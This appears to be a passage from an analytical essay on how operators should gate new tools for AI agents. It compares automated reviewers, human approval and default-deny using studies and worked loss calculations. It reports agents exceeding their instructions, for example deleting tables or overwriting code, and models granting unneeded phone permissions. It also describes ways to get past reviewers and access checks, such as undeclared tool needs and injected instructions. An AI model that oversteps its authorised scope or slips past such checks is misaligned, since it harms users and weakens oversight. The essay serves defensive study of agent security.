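*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running a command in a sandbox first and giving the approving model a report of its effects. In one test, a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a ready-made tool. Auto mode allowed the command, which also overwrote some of the project's source code. In another, auto mode allowed a routine database command that also deleted three tables. The reports revealed both problems. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019.

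This is promising for commands that run on the operator's own machine. It would be much harder for `forward_mailbox`, which runs on the vendor's server. An operator can't test that tool on a real mailbox, because the test would send the mail. The vendor would have to provide a test account that behaves like a real one.

### How much does the reviewer catch?

Anthropic has tested its reviewer on several kinds of dangerous action. It also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The table applies each result to the worked example. In that example, the loss per new tool is 0.99*D* under default-deny and 8.7*D* when asking people like Anthropic's testers.

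| Dangerous actions | Blocked | Expected loss per new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 89% | 1.1*D* |
| 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 83% | 1.7*D* |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94% | 0.6*D* |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic had improved the reviewer | 93% | 0.7*D* |

These losses are close to the loss from default-deny and far below the loss from asking people. They are based on the reviewer wrongly blocking 0.4% of harmless calls, the rate Anthropic measured on 10,000 calls by its own staff. That rate might well be higher for unfamiliar tools.

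The most direct comparison is with the testers, who caught 13.6%. Unlike theirs, the reviewer's performance did not decline over a session. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, so adding their approval to the reviewer's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 52 real cases are harder, because the agent was trying to help and the user had often asked for something similar. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer might take that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found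 no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

They had also accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. This is a reasonable trade for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls. For new tools, however, the stricter first stage alone does better in the worked example, with an expected loss of about 0.74*D* compared with 1.7*D* for both stages. An operator that builds its own reviewer could therefore make it stricter for unmapped tools than for familiar ones.

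After Apollo shared its successful attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught.

In a prompt injection test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without a reviewer, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves. OpenAI's Codex better illustrates how much a reviewer can help when the model is more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automated reviewer.

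*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. According to Yan's summary, automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, which fits Anthropic's own finding that consent is the hard part.

*Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unnecessary access various defences leave open, found that auto mode also depends heavily on the user's words. When the researchers put the instruction to make a particular call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they tried. A reviewer has to respect what users ask for or it would block their work, so an employee who pastes a stranger's instructions into the chat may get little protection. However, Anthropic describes a category of "hard denies",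 such as sending secrets to an outside service, which the reviewer should never approve even at the user's request.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A session counted as seriously harmful if the agent did something the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. This happened in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

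These are shares of a selected subset of sessions. Anthropic started with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then scored each flagged session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action.

This selection could create a difference where none exists. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 2.4%. They might flag more auto mode sessions because, perhaps, blocked actions make a flag more likely. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule this out without knowing how many sessions were flagged in each mode. The bias could also hide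 part of auto mode's advantage.

Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work or using the product differently in other ways. The result is still mildly encouraging, because auto mode allows longer sessions, which give an agent more time to cause harm. But the 1,053-tester study is much better evidence, since people and the reviewer judged the same commands.

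### When the agent approves its own access

An automated reviewer works separately from the agent doing the task. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested what happens without that separation. It had four models use Android phones to do 67 ordinary tasks, such as setting an alarm. At the third step of each task, the model had to deal with a permission request before continuing.

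Some requests were for access the task needed, such as notifications for an alarm. Others were unnecessary but came with a plausible reason. For instance, the clock app asked for the microphone so that the user could stop an alarm by voice. The user only asked for an alarm, so a careful agent would refuse this request or leave the decision to the user.

The models granted between 25.6% and 69.2% of the unnecessary requests. The researchers then tried two additions to the models' instructions. The first told the models to ask themselves whether the task required the permission. The second told them to work through four steps and deny anything not strictly necessary. Each table cell shows the share of unnecessary requests granted, then the share of necessary requests granted.

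| Model | Original instructions | Short question | Four-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% / 100% | 23% / 94% | 0% / 32% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56% / 96% | 18% / 93% | 2% / 53% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 27% / 74% | 16% / 68% | 0.5% / 28% |
| GPT-5 | 26% / 68% | 3% / 35% | 0% / 16% |

The short question helped Gemini and Qwen a lot with little downside, but it also made GPT-5 stop granting about half of the necessary requests it had previously allowed. The four-step check nearly eliminated unnecessary grants, but it made all four models refuse many necessary requests.

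The models' decisions also depended too much on whether the requesting app matched the current task. During a calendar task, they granted 26 of 32 requests that appeared to come from the calendar app, but none of 32 otherwise identical requests from a music app. In another test, the calendar app asked for contacts to share playlists. Gemini granted this in six of nine music tasks and all 14 calendar tasks. The other three models never granted it in music tasks but granted it at least half the time in calendar tasks. The models apparently checked requests less carefully when they seemed to belong to the current task, even if the stated reason was absurd.

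The study used five apps, and its models are no longer the newest, so current agents may do better. Given the results, it's still unwise for an operator to let the agent working to finish a handover decide whether it may use `forward_mailbox`. The researchers suggest separating the task from the permission decision, as Anthropic has done, but they didn't test this.

### Limiting access to the task

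An operator can decide in advance which data and actions a task needs, instead of judging each call. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access-control system for agents that works this way without a list of approved tools. Each permission covers some data and an action on it. An application arranges its data in a hierarchy, so a permission for October 2026 in a calendar also covers every day in that month.

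Suppose that the mail vendor arranges its data as mailboxes containing folders. For the reply to the March invoice, the operator lets the agent read the "Invoices" folder in one employee's mailbox and create drafts. When the agent searches that folder, AC4A handles the call as follows:

1. It intercepts the call before the mail server carries it out.
2. The mail application's own code works out which permissions the call needs, here reading "Invoices".
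3. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent holds from those the call needs.
4. If nothing is left, the call runs. Otherwise AC4A refuses it.

For each action a call needs, let *N* be the data the call needs, and let *h*₁ to *h*ₖ be the data the agent may use for that action. AC4A starts with *R*₀ = {*N*} and forms each *R*ᵢ by removing whatever *h*ᵢ covers from everything in *R*ᵢ₋₁. The call may run only if *R*ₖ is empty for every action.

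Suppose the vendor then adds `forward_mailbox`, which needs to read every folder and send mail. The agent has permission to read only "Invoices" and none to send mail, so AC4A refuses the call, even if nobody reviewing permissions knows the tool exists. A new tool that counted the messages in "Invoices" would run without anyone's approval, which is reasonable because the agent could already read them. This approach applies default-deny to data and actions instead of tools, and it could spare administrators from reviewing many harmless additions.

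The weak point is the second step, because the application states what its own tools need. AC4A's published algorithm checks each action on the list of needs and allows the call if none fails, so a call with an empty list runs. A vendor that forgot to declare any needs for `forward_mailbox`, or lied about them, could get it past the check. An operator would have to refuse any call whose needs are undeclared. Sharma and Grossman say they trust applications to describe their needs accurately, so AC4A offers no protection against something like the fake Postmark package.

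Their evidence consists of two demonstrations, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking using a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. These show that the design can work with real services, but not how many attacks it would stop or whether ordinary operators could write the permissions.

Writing the permissions may be the hardest part, and models are not yet reliable at it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), two classifiers predicted which permissions each task needed. One removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of the tasks. The other, based on Claude Haiku, did so in 11%, but it left more risky access in place. On the benchmark in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), ten frontier models granted much more access than needed, especially when the user's request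 was incomplete.

If one task in nine fails because the agent lacks a permission, administrators will get complaints, and many may respond by granting access to the whole mailbox. Task limits are easier to get right for a narrow, repeated job, such as answering invoices, than for a general assistant whose next task nobody can predict.

### Showing people more before they decide

Some decisions will still reach a person. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval request on 80 reviewers, who did better with more evidence.

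| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last version showed the user's original restriction at the top and described what the action would do, given the earlier steps. For the file meant for the auditor, for example, it showed that the attachment contained raw invoice data. People could open the records behind each statement. It did not indicate whether the action broke the user's restriction.

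Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the facts. Organising them better seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People also became slightly less willing to approve safe requests. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 such requests with each version.

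A catch rate of 76% would reduce the expected loss in the worked example from 5.6*D* to about 2.5*D*, still well above default-deny's 0.99*D*. The catch rate may be lower in practice, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe and each person saw only twelve. Fifty decisions at 33 seconds each would take almost half an hour. Better requests therefore suit a few important decisions, such as an administrator's first review of a new tool, more than prompts that employees see many times a day.

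The software that collected the evidence could also use it to block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small open models, blocking cut the number of runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The software had the user's restrictions and a complete record of where each file's contents came from, which real systems often can't provide. With incomplete records, its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64%.

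The gate has three possible verdicts, "allowed", "violation" and "unknown", and it blocks anything unknown. A new tool would often be unknown, because the software has no record of how it handles data. This default is cautious, but with incomplete records, the agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

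### Does automation take control away from users?

The main objection to these alternatives is that software makes decisions people should make for themselves, often without their noticing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* raises this objection and argues that users' instructions are too vague to settle every case. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so better models can't recover it. The same attacks that work on an agent may also work on a model reviewing it. And when a hidden check blocks something legitimate, users can't tell why or judge how far to trust the check.

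The paper adds that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 production systems it examined relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. It took this as a sign that companies had learned to depend on people. Auto mode has since become the default setting, which weakens that argument but doesn't affect the other arguments.

One reply is that frequent prompts give people less control than they seem to. Participants in Yan's study reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, including standing rules, where they let the most overreach through, so feeling in control is weak evidence of being protected. A person who approves 86% of clearly dangerous commands also isn't exercising much control over them.

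The same study shows that returning decisions to people can let overreach through. Its automated reviewer could not block anything itself, and people approved 46% of the overreach it passed to them. If the reviewer had blocked the ten actions it passed on, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions.

People may not have preferred this. Most of them were happy for the assistant to call the airport, although the task didn't require it. The objection is strong for mild overreach like that, because what matters is what the user wants, and a model's output is only a guess at that. It is much weaker for Thursday's theft, since nobody at the company wants a stranger to get the mailbox.

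An attacker could fool the reviewer, but designers can reduce that risk. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, never sees the messages in which attackers usually hide their instructions. Rules in ordinary code don't have this weakness, and a person can write them before the work begins. A rule against sending mailboxes outside the company gives that person more control over Thursday's call than a prompt in which they have to notice one strange address.

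Visibility is harder to defend, as Michael and Roesner's survey suggests, but it doesn't require a prompt for every action. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied cared whether an action matched their intention, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. For document edits, a readable record and an undo button would meet much of that need. They wouldn't help once a mailbox had been forwarded, so the decision to allow forwarding has to come before the tool call. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

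## What does the evidence predict for each policy?

Nobody has compared the harm from warn-and-allow, ask and default-deny on the same set of new tools, but a small calculation can show what the existing measurements imply and which unknowns matter most. On the assumptions below, default-deny lets about a quarter as many harmful tools run as warn-and-allow does. Most of this reduction comes from tools that stay off because nobody requests them, and very little from people reviewing tools well.

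### Five assumptions

The earlier worked example assumed that the approver under default-deny never lets a harmful tool through. That assumption favored default-deny, so this example assumes the approver makes as many mistakes as someone answering a prompt.

Suppose a company encounters *N* new tools in a year, and a share *p* of them would do harm if they ran. Under default-deny, someone requests a share *e* of the blocked tools. A warning stops a harmful tool with probability *w*, and a review stops one with probability *r*, the catch rate. Each tool is reviewed at most once, and the decision is permanent.

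The inputs are all assumptions: 200 new tools, of which 2% are harmful and 30% are requested, a 5% chance that a warning stops a harmful tool, and a 13.6% chance that a review does. Only the 13.6% comes directly from a measurement, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

| Policy | Harmful tools that run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warn-and-allow | *Np*(1 − *w*) | 3.80 |
| Ask | *Np*(1 − *r*) | 3.46 |
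| Default-deny | *Npe*(1 − *r*) | 1.04 |

Four harmful tools arrive in the year. Ask stops only 0.34 more of them than warn-and-allow, because the reviewer is hardly better than a warning. Default-deny stops 2.42 more than ask, because nobody requests 70% of the tools. Even if the approver said yes to every request, only 1.2 harmful tools would run.

This result assumes that people request harmful tools no more often than harmless ones. But a dishonest vendor would try to make a tool attractive, as the publisher of the fake Postmark package did. If someone requests every harmful tool, default-deny lets 3.46 of them run, the same number as ask.

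It also assumes that the agent would eventually call every harmful tool that is switched on. If the agent called only the tools that people would have requested anyway, 1.14 harmful tools would run under warn-and-allow, and default-deny would have almost no advantage. The assumption is probably too pessimistic for a non-malicious tool that nobody needs. But an attacker can make an agent use a tool that no employee wants, as happened with `forward_mailbox` on Thursday. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that an attacker who successfully plants instructions gains access to every tool the agent has, and that almost all MCP client programs enable new tools automatically.

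### How good are the inputs?

The figure of 200 new tools is arbitrary, but it affects only the totals, not the comparison between policies. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 versions and found that adding a tool was one of the most frequent changes.

The share of tools that are harmful depends on what counts as harm. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. They ran only the 4,287 that a pattern search had flagged, so they may have missed some malicious ones. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 MCP servers and found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the model, although the scan could not detect disguised instructions. After correcting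 for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of the servers had a serious weakness, most often that outsiders could reach them without logging in.

The assumed 2% lies between these figures, but neither directly measures harm. A weak server may never harm anyone, and a legitimate tool such as `forward_mailbox` can do a lot of harm if someone misuses it.

The evidence for what share of tools people would request is only indirect. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports tests in which four of Claude Code's dozens of tools accounted for 92% of its calls. The tasks in *MCPEvol-Bench* come with about 26 tools on average and need about four calls. A company does many different tasks in a year, so it would use a larger share of its tools than any single task does. A share of 30% is therefore plausible, but so are 15% and 60%.

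The 5% figure for warnings is a guess. Anthropic's testers blocked about 5% of dangerous commands after seeing 50 or more prompts, and those prompts paused the work until someone answered. A warning that doesn't pause the work would probably stop a smaller share, especially for a tool that does its damage on the first call.

Anthropic measured the 13.6% on shell commands, not on tools. Its testers saw one dangerous command in the middle of a task, whereas an administrator reviewing `forward_mailbox` could spend an hour on it and look up the vendor. The extra time and research should raise the catch rate. But a dangerous command shows at least part of what it does, while a tool's description contains only what the vendor chose to write. Nobody seems to have measured how often administrators reject harmful new tools.

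The calculation also leaves out changes to a tool after its review. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. About 4.2% had moved to a different internet host. Most of these changes were surely routine, but at least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. If one in a hundred harmless tools later became harmful, nearly two more harmful tools would run under warn-and-allow and about 0.6 more under default-deny.

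### Adding a grace period

Suppose the company starts with warn-and-allow and switches to default-deny after agents have called two of the four harmful tools. Warnings stop 5% of harmful tools, so on average 1.9 of the first two run. Default-deny lets an average of 0.52 of the other two run. The total is 2.42, more than twice as many as under immediate default-deny.

More harmful tools get through if the deadline prompts someone to submit every remaining tool for approval. If approvers catch 13.6% of the harmful ones, they let another 1.73 through, for a total of 3.63. If they approve everything without looking, the total is 3.9, slightly more than if the company had kept warn-and-allow.

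The log from a grace period may save some reviews and delays, but in this example the grace period also lets 1.38 more harmful tools run than immediate default-deny does. Immediate default-deny needs only 60 reviews. If letting one harmful tool run is worse than doing about 43 reviews, immediate default-deny is better even if the grace period makes every review unnecessary.

This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that agents call half of the harmful tools. A shorter grace period would expose the company to fewer harmful tools, but an attacker who knows when it ends can act before then.

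### When is default-deny worth the trouble?

Let *H* be the loss from one harmful tool and *A* the cost of one review, including the delay to whoever requested the tool. Compared with warn-and-allow, default-deny adds *Ne* reviews and prevents *Np*[(1 − *w*) − *e*(1 − *r*)] harmful tools from running. It therefore pays when

*H*/*A* > *e* / (*p*[(1 − *w*) − *e*(1 − *r*)]).

With the assumed values, 60 reviews prevent 2.76 harmful tools from running, or about one for every 22 reviews. If a review takes an hour of work and delay, default-deny is worthwhile only when a harmful tool would do more harm than losing about 22 hours. A leaked mailbox would probably do far more harm than that, but a calendar entry on the wrong day would do less.

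If someone requests every harmful tool, the company needs about 63 reviews to prevent 0.34 harmful tools from running. The break-even then rises to about 183 reviews.

The share of tools that are harmful matters almost as much. If that share is only 0.16%, as with the confirmed malicious skills, the break-even is about 270 reviews, even when people request only 30% of the harmful tools. If the share is 7.6%, the break-even is about six reviews.

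These figures don't count the benefits lost when default-deny keeps useful tools off. In the example, 137 harmless tools stay off because nobody requests them, and some would have been useful. The manager who never learns that `forward_mailbox` exists will keep exporting mail by hand. If each missing tool costs the company as much as one review, the break-even rises from 22 reviews to about 71.

If the system asks once per tool, ask is a very small improvement on warn-and-allow, but it takes little time. It needs 200 prompts to stop 0.34 more harmful tools than warn-and-allow, or about 580 prompts for each one. The people who wrote standing rules in Yan's study spent about nine seconds on each, and 580 prompts at that speed take less than an hour and a half. Ask would look poor if each prompt took as long as an administrator's review. Default-deny with one-hour reviews becomes better than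 ask once the harm from one tool is equivalent to more than about 25 hours of work.

### What would a better reviewer change?

The table shows the result for four catch rates. "Break-even" is the number of reviews that avoiding one harmful tool must be worth before default-deny is better than warn-and-allow.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harmful tools that run if every new tool gets a review | Harmful tools that run under default-deny | Break-even | Break-even if people request every harmful tool |
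|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 4.00 | 1.20 | 23 | Never pays |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3.46 | 1.04 | 22 | 183 |
| Yan's participants who decided every action | 60% | 1.60 | 0.48 | 18 | 29 |
| Anthropic's automated reviewer | 89% | 0.44 | 0.13 | 16 | 19 |

A better reviewer hardly affects whether default-deny is worthwhile if people don't request most harmful tools. But if harmful tools are attractive enough that every one gets requested by someone, the reviewer is the only protection left. Raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 89% then cuts the break-even from 183 reviews to 19.

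A good reviewer also makes default-deny less necessary. If the automated reviewer checked every new tool and still caught 89% of the harmful ones, 0.44 harmful tools would run, fewer than under default-deny with a human approver like Anthropic's testers. But the 89% also comes from shell commands, and Yan's 60% comes from an assistant exceeding its task. Either reviewer could do much worse on a harmful tool with an innocent description.

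### Prediction: repeated blocks lead to broader rules

Past behaviour suggests that many operators won't keep to their policy, although the calculation so far has assumed they will. After several blocks on one server's tools, an operator will tend to allow the whole server.

This prediction has the best evidence of the six. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* traced many fixes that granted too much access to trial and error, and the broad shell rules that Claude Code users write fit the same pattern. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. When a command fails inside the sandbox, several coding agents offer to rerun it outside, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that repeated offers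 push users to disable the sandbox altogether.

Most of this evidence concerns people who were tired of prompts, and an operator may respond differently to a block. No study has followed the same operators before and after a series of blocks on new tools. The prediction would be wrong if whole-server rules were no more common after an operator's fifth block than after the first.

If the company ends up allowing every tool from the servers that supply half of its new tools, about 2.5 harmful tools would run under its nominally default-deny policy, instead of 1.04.

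### Prediction: operators use "ask" to put off deciding

Operators who can choose between allowing, asking and blocking will mostly choose "ask" for new tools, and will keep that rule long after they have seen enough calls to decide.

There is good experimental evidence that people choose "ask". Yan's participants chose it for 114 of 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 rule-writers chose it for all four categories. Uncertainty explains much of this, but not all. In 22 cases, a participant had earlier given the same answer, "allow" or "never", to both examples in a category, and in 10 of those cases the participant still chose "ask" for the rule.

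The evidence that people then fail to decide is weak, because participants in Yan's study spent about 11 minutes on it on average and weren't administrators. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% of practitioners said they refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

An operator could check this by reviewing every "ask" rule after three months. If most of the rules for tools with at least ten calls have become "allow" or "block", people were sensibly using "ask" to gather information.

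### Prediction: most warnings go unread

Few people will read a warning about a new tool while it still matters, and warnings will stop hardly any harmful tools.

By contrast, two thirds of the 115 practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they check an agent's reasoning or logs, and 74% said they review its changes by hand. But people tend to overstate how careful they are, and developers have a reason to check changes even when they aren't thinking about security, because they want the code to work. When researchers watched people install an Android app, only 17% looked at the permissions.

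That makes it fairly likely that most warnings go unread. The 5% chance that a warning stops a harmful tool is much less certain, because nobody has measured it for agent tools. An operator could test it by adding a harmless tool with an alarming warning, such as "sends mail outside the company", and measuring what share of people switch it off before its second call. A result above 25% would be strong evidence against the prediction, but warn-and-allow would still need about 74% to match default-deny in the calculation.

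### Prediction: reviewers catch more in a short queue

Someone who reviews a few requested tools outside a task should catch a larger share of the harmful ones than someone who answers prompts during a task. If so, the calculation understates the benefit of default-deny, because it uses the same catch rate for both.

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught more when they had more evidence. Neither study compared prompts with an administrator's queue, so the support is moderate.

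Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effects of such a decline. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a limit of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that the benefit of sending fewer actions follows from the assumed decline, and no real people took part.

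An operator could test the prediction by planting the same harmful test tools in an administrator's queue and in employees' prompts. Similar catch rates in the two places would refute it.

### Prediction: approvals bunch before a deadline

If a grace period has a fixed end, many approvals will arrive in its last few days, and reviewers will examine those tools less carefully.

The evidence for this prediction is weak. Google published no monthly figures for its Android deadline, and the website and email schemes had no deadlines. The prediction rests mainly on the idea that people put off work that brings them no immediate benefit.

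If it is right, the bunching itself could do harm. Turan's formula, again with a limit of 25, predicts that someone who reviews 60 tools in one sitting catches 79% of the harmful ones, while someone who reviews 200 catches 38%. The absolute figures are too optimistic because the formula assumes that reviewers start out perfect.

If approvals came at a steady rate, 10% of them would fall in the last three days of a 30-day grace period. A share of 30% or more would support the prediction, and a share close to 10% would refute it.

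### Prediction: nobody requests most blocked tools

Agents seem to use a few tools for most of their work, so people should miss only a minority of the new tools that the company blocks. Default-deny's advantage in the calculation depends more on this prediction than on any other.

The evidence is weak to moderate because it describes how often agents call tools they already have. Requests for tools could be rarer than those calls imply, since people can't request a tool they have never heard of. Requests could also be more common if the agent tells its user about each block and suggests requesting the tool.

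A company on default-deny could count requests for blocked tools within a few months. If staff requested more than two thirds of the blocked tools, the prediction would be wrong, although default-deny would still let fewer harmful tools run than a policy of asking users. It would be more serious if staff requested nearly all the harmful tools and few of the harmless ones. The company couldn't detect this from an ordinary log because it doesn't know which tools are harmful. It would need to plant test tools with attractive descriptions and see whether staff request them more often than other tools.
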